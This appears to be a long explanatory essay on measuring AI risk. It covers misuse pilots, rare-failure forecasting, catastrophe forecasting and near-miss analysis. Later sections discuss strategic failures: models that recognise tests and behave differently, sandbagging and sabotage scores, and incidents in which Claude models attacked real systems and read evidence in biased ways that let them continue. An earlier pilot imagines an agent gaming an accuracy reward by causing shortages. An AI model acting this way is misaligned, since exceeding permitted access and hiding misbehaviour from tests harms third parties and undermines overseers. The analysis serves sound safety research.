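This conclusion is too strong, partly because their log includes his comments on only the three altered estimates. If he accepted the other nine, he did very well, since picking three of the twelve at random would produce exactly those three only one time in 220. But if he objected to nine of the twelve, those would include all three altered ones by luck 38% of the time. Three errors is also a small sample, since a reviewer who catches only half of such errors will catch all three one time in eight. The warning probably also made him more suspicious than usual.

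His comments on the first two steps were mild, but the error there was also large. Multiplying the original estimates for the three steps gives about 32%. Altering only the first two raises the product to 69%, while altering all three lowers it to 19%, because the third error works in the opposite direction. A reviewer who checked only the final figure might have found nothing odd.

Even a perfect result from the reviewer would show only that the expert and the team agree, and both could be wrong. The team had labeled its source material for all three estimates as weak. An altered number is also easier to notice than a missing step, because the omission leaves nothing on the page to question. Murray and colleagues describe a related problem with estimating very narrow steps. Each expert may imagine a different way for the step to happen, so the combined estimates may not describe a coherent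 attack.

A better version would use ten reviewers and alter three of the twelve estimates, chosen at random for each reviewer. It would warn only half of the reviewers and record every reviewer's comments on every estimate. The resulting 30 altered and 90 unaltered estimates would be enough to measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they object to unaltered estimates. Some alterations should delete a step instead of changing a number.

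Murray and colleagues also tested an AI model as a substitute for human estimators. They gave it results from two hacking benchmarks that measure similar skills, and asked how much AI help would raise an attacker's chances. The two sets of estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the model is consistent, but its estimates could all be too high or too low. They closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but this doesn't show which group was right.

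### Testing one causal step: novices in a laboratory

In a common misuse scenario, an AI model gives an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous pathogen. Written tests can show whether the model knows the relevant biology, and leading models already outperform experts on some of them, including tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. It is harder to check whether the person can turn the model's answers into successful laboratory work. Few studies had tested this by having people do the laboratory work, and those had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

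Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial of this step with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Without random assignment, keener or better-prepared people might have chosen to use AI, and their success would have looked like an effect of the model. The team registered the trial in advance and registered its statistical plan before learning who had been in which group. Independent judges decided the outcomes. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks.

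A trial can find no significant difference even when AI has a real effect. Suppose that 5% of novices finish the tasks without AI, and that each group has 76 people. The 5% and the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. If AI doesn't help, the trial will find no significant difference about 95% of the time. The table shows how often the trial would miss a real effect of a given size, and how strongly a null result would favor "no effect" over an effect of that size.

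| Novices who finish with AI help | Chance of missing the effect | Likelihood ratio for "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 20% | About 5 |
| 40% | Below 0.1% | Over 1,000 |

On these assumptions, the result almost rules out a model that turns ordinary people into competent laboratory workers, but barely counts against one that doubles their chances of success. A doubling could still matter, because if 1,000 people attempted something dangerous, 100 would succeed instead of 50.

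The trial also isn't direct evidence about a scenario set in late 2026, because models have become much more capable since. Our expectations now should depend on why the earlier models failed to help. One explanation is that laboratory skill comes from practice, so better written advice adds little. Another is that the models of 2025 made too many mistakes, or that novices couldn't get good answers out of them. Both explanations predict Hong and colleagues' result, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. A new trial with current models could help distinguish them, because it should find a larger effect if the problem was the quality of the help, but little effect again if it was a lack of practice.

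A new trial could have three groups: one without AI, one with a mid-2025 model (if it is still available) and one with a current model. If only the group with the current model did better, the reason would probably be that models had improved. With just two groups, a change since 2025 might come from different volunteers or easier tasks. Murray and colleagues base their own estimates mainly on benchmarks because such studies are expensive and quickly go out of date, as each one concerns particular models.

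The trial's most lasting lesson may be that models can do very well on those written biology tests without making novices much more successful in the laboratory. A company that tightens its safeguards when a model passes such a test may therefore be acting earlier than it needs to. That is the safer mistake, but the company shouldn't treat the score as a measure of what its users can do.

Someone who still finds the misuse scenario credible for late 2026 should name specifically what has changed, so that the next experimenter can test it. For example, a current model might be able to watch the novice's work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen.

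### From plausibility to observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about malicious use into three stages, which help show where a pilot test fits. *Plausibility* is whether an AI system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. *Performance* is how well the system does it, including its reliability, its cost, and how it compares with other methods. *Observed use* is whether people actually use it that way.

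| Stage | Typical evidence | Why a "no" may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Experts try to make the system do it | A better prompt, extra tools or more training might have worked |
| Performance | Benchmarks and experiments with people | The effect may be too small for the experiment to detect, or the real users may be more skilled |
| Observed use | Company monitoring, journalism, incident databases | People who do this try to hide it |

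The trial with novices belongs to the performance stage. It doesn't show whether a model has ever helped one gifted beginner, or whether anybody with bad intentions is trying. The same three stages can also apply to autonomous agents, and Huang and colleagues' simulated scenarios would then belong to the performance stage too.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin for the plausibility stage. Testers should treat a dangerous ability as plausible if a model comes close to it and extra training or better tools typically improve models by more than the remaining distance. Testers still have to judge how close is close enough, so two teams could disagree, and a procedure pilot could measure how often they do.

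Before a pilot starts, someone has to choose which harmful uses to test. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that the assessment can only be as broad as this list of threats, which may come from experts, past incidents or policymakers' worries. So a pilot of one use can't support the claim that a framework covers every route to harm.

### A pilot on one page

A small team could use a simulation to test whether an agent like the one in the insulin story learns to make low forecasts that come true by causing shortages. The numbers below are invented.

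| | |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | When forecasts determine how much stock arrives, an agent rewarded for accuracy learns to forecast below real demand |
| **Comparison** | The same agent, reward and simulated customers, but with plentiful stock whatever the forecast |
| **Result against the claim** | Forecasts in the first group average less than 5% of demand below those in the second |
| **Sample** | 20 separate training runs in each group |
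| **Judge** | Someone outside the team, who calculates the difference from the logs without knowing which group is which |

The sample size is the number of trained agents, 40, regardless of how many weeks each one forecasts. Simulating 10,000 weeks with a single agent would mostly show that this agent behaves consistently. Suppose that average forecasts vary between agents in the same group with a standard deviation of 6% of demand, and that the true difference between the groups is 10%. With 20 agents in each group, the measured difference would fall below 5% by chance less than one time in 200, compared with about one time in 11 with five agents in each group.

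The team also needs to check that the agents tried some low forecasts during training, because an agent that never tries one can't learn that low forecasts are rewarded. If the agents didn't try any, the run is invalid. The team has to decide whether the run is valid before looking at the difference between the groups.

Goldstein and Sastry observe that a company's employees know its system best, but as judges they may have an incentive to play down risks if they believe the company wants to ship the product. Outside contractors face less of this pressure, although a nondisclosure agreement might discourage them from speaking publicly. An independent body could oversee the testing and make sure the public hears about important results. In the insulin pilot, the company that sells the forecasting product could build the simulation, but somebody else should hold the logs and publish the outcome.

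### Failing a pilot and passing one

We usually learn more about a framework from a failed pilot than from a successful one, because a route to harm needs every one of its steps. Suppose the insulin story has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working as described. The chance that all five work is about 33%. A pilot that proves one step works raises that chance only to about 41%, while a pilot that proves one step doesn't work lowers it to zero, although the framework may still describe other routes to harm.

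Pilots tend to run under favorable conditions. A framework's developers train the raters, choose clear incidents and answer questions. If the raters can't agree even then, people in a busy company probably won't either. Even if they agree, the framework may still fail when a tired reviewer applies it to a confusing incident. A pilot that tests a single step of a scenario also has favorable conditions when the experimenter removes complications that would interrupt the step in real life. Such a pilot is too small to reveal very rare failures, and an agent that recognizes the trial may behave differently in it.

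When the claim is only that something *can* happen, however, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. One agent that learns to forecast low proves that agents can learn this, but 20 that don't might have learned it with a different reward or longer training. People who defend a framework sometimes switch between the two kinds of claim, announcing that agents generally learn to create shortages and then, after a failed pilot, saying they meant only that an agent could. The one-page design prevents this by stating the claim as an average over many runs. If its author believes only that such agents are possible, the design should state that claim instead, and the team should spend its money trying as hard as it can to produce one.

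## Failures too rare to observe

A *rare failure* is so unlikely in any single use that ordinary testing will probably never reveal it. A widely used AI system can still produce it often, because people use the system far more often than anyone tests it.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The usual shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide three by the number of clean trials, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials.

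The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure 74% of the time, so a result with no failures barely distinguishes it from an agent that never fails.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match those in use, and that the testers notice every failure. If the 3,000 tasks are 30 situations with 100 trivial variations each, and the agent always acts the same way in a given situation, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%. If the testers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles. Developers also tend to fix whatever a test finds and run it again. A clean second run on the same tasks shows that the fixes worked on those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones.

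Whether a test reveals a harmful answer can depend heavily on how many answers are sampled and on the exact wording of the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of giving one to an innocent-looking paraphrase of the same question.

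OpenAI has tried to make test conditions realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these responses with the rates after release. Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2.

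Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including their tools. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though users' messages had changed in the meantime. Simulated tools are therefore at least as serious a concern as unrepresentative prompts when testing an agent.

Realistic tests can still be too small to catch rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated deployment can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

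### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test reveals more if it records how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that never appeared in the test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will get in use.
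2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the bad behavior. This is the query's *elicitation probability*.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

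The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which gives a straight line on this scale.

Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries.

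| Queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the bad behavior. But the worst of a million queries would produce it about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low only 34% of the time, so they overestimated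 the risk more often than they underestimated it.

They also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most needed for questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. On those questions the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the simpler method.

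In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the "bad behavior" was one fixed sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate its probability directly. But a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller check, the team sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

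Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking this would be expensive.

Angell and colleagues have since reduced the sampling needed in the second step for whole answers. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 under the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique is called *importance sampling*, and it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals and a judge that recognizes harm.

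### Inputs missing from the sample

A line fitted to test results cannot account for a kind of input that was absent from the test. Suppose one user in 100,000 writes in a way that reliably breaks a model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 queries will miss this kind of input 99% of the time, and its ten highest scores will then come only from ordinary queries. But a million uses will include about ten that break the safeguards.

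Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts could also be too low on natural data. They used real prompts that a public data set marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues had tended to be too high, but another model had written their queries from a single instruction for each substance, and real users are probably more varied.

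Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecaster can't predict rare failures if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, so they propose changing the model. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimized attacks on it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. After the researchers trained the model to make the forecast accurate, the forecast's squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak also fell greatly.

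This training used examples of the rare attacks, and the researchers tested it only on the same kinds of attack. It therefore makes known dangers more predictable, but there is no evidence that it helps with dangers nobody has thought of. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this delayed leaking and didn't find it.

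Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They generate prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the most extreme tenth, and 30% of the final group count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method can find extremely long responses, including from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimate their probability. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure for stringing words together. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often real users will see the behavior.

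### Scoring a forecast of catastrophe

People can run a chatbot millions of times to look for rare failures. A global catastrophe will happen at most a few times, so forecasts of one are very hard to score. For example, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance by some date is more accurate than one who gives it 1%.

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
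| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't happen | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance of happening by a certain date, and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001. A forecaster who says 51% instead of 50% about an ordinary event that then happens gains 100 times as much. The likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so the absence of a catastrophe shifts the odds between the two forecasters by less than 1%. It would take about 330 independent forecasts like these, with no catastrophe in any of them, to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1.

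If two forecasters both give a catastrophe a small probability, the Brier score hardly separates them even if the catastrophe happens and one thought it ten times as likely as the other did. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly in that case, and its penalty is infinite for anyone who said zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it partly for this reason, since a forecaster can recover from one disastrous Brier score but not from an infinite penalty. The paper rejects some scholars' proposal to punish underestimates of catastrophe more than overestimates, because forecasters would then stop reporting what they believe. Policymakers can instead allow for the greater harm of underestimates once they have honest forecasts.

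### Two camps and their track records

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, left its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts divided over the risk of extinction. They worked through four stages, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. FRI could not wait until 2100 to score the long-run questions, so it rewarded participants on those questions for predicting other participants' forecasts.

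According to Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. (Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.) The table gives their forecasts of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It also includes a newer survey from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked experts in May and June 2026 about the same kind of event under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

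| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' two forecasts for 2100 differ almost as much as the two camps' forecasts did in 2022, which might suggest that the camps disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

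A survey after the tournament doesn't support that explanation. When participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption, so most of the disagreement concerned what such an AI would do. Superforecasters who doubted extinction argued, for instance, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

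Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Across participants, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-run risk, so it gave no reason to prefer either group's long-run forecasts.

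Someone who worries about AI could object that the AI questions should count for more. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The product of the experts' probabilities for all four results is about 65 times that of the superforecasters'.

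That factor is too high, because all four results had much the same cause, namely that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as one surprise, the results favor the experts by a factor of two or three. They also concern only the speed of progress. On climate technology, experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for superforecasters. Perhaps experts expect fast progress in any field and were right about AI because it did progress fast.

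Smaller disasters will give better evidence, and sooner. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. But the superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than the experts, so the outcome may do little to settle the older dispute.

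### Counting near misses

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, since reactor cores almost never melt. They deal with it by studying near misses, or *precursors*, which are events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. For each one, an analyst estimates the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of accidents to expect from such events.

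The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its precursor program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The agency counts an event as a precursor if the chance of severe core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million. A "significant" precursor is one for which that chance was at least one in 1,000. The NRC identified one in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had several degraded conditions at once.

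Most reported events at nuclear plants don't come close to causing core damage. Hunter (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*, counts 138 event reports from plant operators in 2023. Initial screening eliminated 119, and analysts examined the other 19. In October 2024, a pressure-relief valve at the South Texas Project nuclear plant failed to open from the control room. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, calculated that the failure had raised the probability of core damage by three in a million.

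The same arithmetic could work for the bank whose AI agent sends payments. Suppose human reviewers catch 20 large payments to the wrong people in one year. If reviewers miss 2% of such payments, and the bank fails to recover the money half the time, the expected number of large losses is 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 a year. But review and recovery may not fail independently. If reviewers mostly miss payments on holiday weekends, when nobody is available to recover the money, the figure could be as high as 0.4.

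Near misses are also much easier to forecast and score than disasters. If one framework implies five near misses next year, another implies 20, and the bank records 18, the likelihood ratio favors the second by about 21,000 to 1 (assuming that near misses occur independently at a constant rate). The bank can test the reviewers separately by slipping fake payments into the queue, which gives each link its own evidence even though no disaster has happened.

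This works better for reactors than it currently would for AI. Engineers know a reactor's barriers and have long records of how often valves and generators fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards, and a new model can suddenly change a safeguard's failure rate. Even for reactors, the program is mainly meant to estimate the risk from all plants together, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). An estimate for a single company with one kind of agent would be much rougher.

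The number of near misses recorded also depends on whether people notice and report them, so better monitoring can make a system look more dangerous. Some disasters may have no precursors. The most worrying case is a system that avoids harmful actions until it predicts they will succeed.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate of risk always relies on an argument, and the argument could be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth as their main example. They split the probability of disaster into two parts:

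P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 100. The chance that the argument is seriously mistaken and disaster occurs is then one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure. Refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the overall chance of disaster.

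A second argument helps much more if it relies on different assumptions. If each argument independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second part falls to one in 100 million. Two arguments that share test data or a model of the system offer far less protection.

The weak point in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which someone has to estimate without relying on that argument. A pessimist can produce an alarming total by choosing a high probability, while an optimist can reply that most things don't destroy the world, even when the proof that they won't is bad. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it does show that anyone defending a tiny total must also defend a low value for this probability.

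In 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction by 2030. Suppose there was a 1% chance that their reasoning had missed something important, and that in that case the chance of extinction was one in 1,000. The total chance would then be about 11 in a million. Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake seems fair, since the same group gave only a 2.3% chance to AI's Mathematical Olympiad gold medal.

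## Failures by systems that respond to the test

A *strategic failure* is a failure by a system whose behavior depends on whether it expects people to observe, test or stop it. This definition concerns only behavior, so the system need not be conscious. Enough realistic tests will eventually reveal a rare failure, but they may never reveal a strategic one, because the system may behave differently when it expects a test.

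### Four explanations for one bad payment

Suppose the bank's AI agent sends $200,000 to the wrong account. At least four explanations could fit, and each suggests a different way to make the error less common.

| Explanation | What happened | What should lower the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rare random failure | An unlucky choice of words led to a bad output | Nothing about the situation; the error just seldom recurs |
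| Mistake | The agent misread a blurred invoice | A clearer invoice |
| Role-play | The instructions read like a crime story, and the agent played the embezzler | Plainer instructions |
| Strategic failure | The agent acted as if nobody would check this payment | A sign that somebody will check |

One payment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an experimenter can replay the situation many times and change one thing at a time. The explanations can also overlap. For example, an agent playing an embezzler may wait until nobody is looking because that is what the character would do, so its failure would be both role-play and strategic.

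### The indistinguishability argument

People who worry about strategic failures often argue that good test results can't rule them out:

1. Suppose a system would misbehave in real use but not while it expects a test.
2. The system can tell tests from real use.
3. It never slips, so it behaves well in every test.
4. Behavior in tests is the only evidence anyone has.
5. Good results are then just as probable from this system as from a well-behaved one, so they can't separate the two.

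The first step only supposes that such a system exists, so the argument is no evidence that any actual model is strategic.

The likelihood ratio is 1 only if the third step holds exactly. Suppose a strategic system has a 10% chance of failing at least one test in each round, and a well-behaved system never fails any. Passing every test in one round then multiplies the odds that a system is strategic by 0.9, but doing so in ten independent rounds multiplies them by about 0.35.

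How consistently a strategic system must behave well depends on when it would misbehave. If it misbehaves whenever it expects no check, it needs to be consistent only in tests, but its users will run into the misbehavior. A system that waits for one valuable opportunity also has to behave well in ordinary use, which could be very hard across millions of uses. If it mistook an ordinary moment for its opportunity once in 10 million uses, it would slip about 100 times in a billion. Those slips would expose it only if people noticed them and didn't dismiss them as mistakes or role-play.

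The fourth step is false because researchers can also study a model's internal activity, replay its past actions with altered evidence, and monitor it after release. In a LessWrong post on how to test for *scheming* (roughly, gaming the training process to gain power later), Guive says that failing to find hostile thoughts inside a model is evidence against scheming, but only weak evidence while the tools for reading those thoughts are poor.

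### How well models recognize tests

The second step depends on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

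The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, using a different set of transcripts.

Some of this apparent skill may have little to do with recognizing tests. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so someone who labeled every chat a test and everything else real would score about 0.60. The writing style of the model in the transcript also matters, as all the models that Li and colleagues compared on this point rated real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test also prompts it to consider something it might not have otherwise,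 so the team treats its scores as an upper bound. But this bound assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of good behavior in real use if a model can recognize tests, even imperfectly. Suppose a strategic model rates how much each occasion looks like a test, and its ratings for tests and for real uses follow two bell curves of equal width. It misbehaves only on the occasions it rates least test-like. The table shows how often it could misbehave in real use and still have a 95% chance of passing all 1,000 independent tests.

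| AUROC | Share of real uses with misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (no recognition) | 0.005% |
| 0.76 | 0.2% |
| 0.89 | 1.6% |

These figures depend heavily on the far ends of the curves, which nobody has measured. A system that misbehaved in 1.6% of real uses would do so 16,000 times in a million uses, so monitoring after release could catch it even if the tests did not.

Models also mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organization, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of some runs. They also report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, a published document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports significantly more such remarks than in earlier models.

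A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. These results come from different tests and detection methods, so they don't form a trend.

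### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A model that recognizes a test may still respond honestly. In the tests that Huang and colleagues used for their loss-of-control score, models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes recognizing a monitor, but only 0.18 for deliberate underperformance and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong awareness but rarely acted on it, while Gemini 3 Pro acted on it much more often.

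The gap between these averages suggests that awareness alone doesn't produce strategic behavior. But the scores come from different tasks, so we can't conclude that about a quarter of the models that recognize a test go on to exploit it. A model that hid its tendencies well would also score low on a test for hiding them, so low scores are weakest as evidence about the models that would worry us most.

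A more direct approach is to change a model's recognition of tests and see whether its behavior changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness shifted safety-relevant behavior. This shows that the signals influence behavior in those models, but not that the models have hidden long-term goals, since a model could have learned that tests call for extra caution.

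### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In the best-documented real case, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four such incidents, seven runs in all. Each model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. This case differs from the usual story, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

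In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents by saying that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. For the September assessment, its researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence. Some of the results were:

| Model and its stated view of the target | Change to the evidence | Effect |
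|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: part of a simulation | Signs that the internet was real | Almost no change in its actions |
| Mythos 5: part of a simulation | A plain statement that the host was on the live internet | It stopped using its original route |
| Internal research model: part of a copy of the internet | A real company's name replaced by a fictional one | The share of replays in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to 0% |
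| Opus 4.7: a real company taking part in the exercise | A record showing an established business | Almost no change, from 69% acting against the target to 67% |
| Opus 4.7: a real company taking part in the exercise | A notice forbidding access | The share acting against the target fell from 69% to 23% |

All three models attacked real systems, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 4.7 mostly accepted that its target was real and assumed it had permission. Evidence about permission therefore affected its behavior, but better evidence that the target was real did not.

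Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. If it had made an honest mistake, signs that the target was real should have made it more careful. At one point, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. If it had been completely indifferent to real harm, the plain statement shouldn't have stopped it. Anthropic settled on a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This would explain why separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, though the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions during the incident.

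Anthropic arrived at this explanation after seeing much of the evidence, so the explanation still needs to be tested on new predictions. For example, if it is right, a model with no stake in finishing the task should interpret the same evidence more accurately, even when given the whole history.

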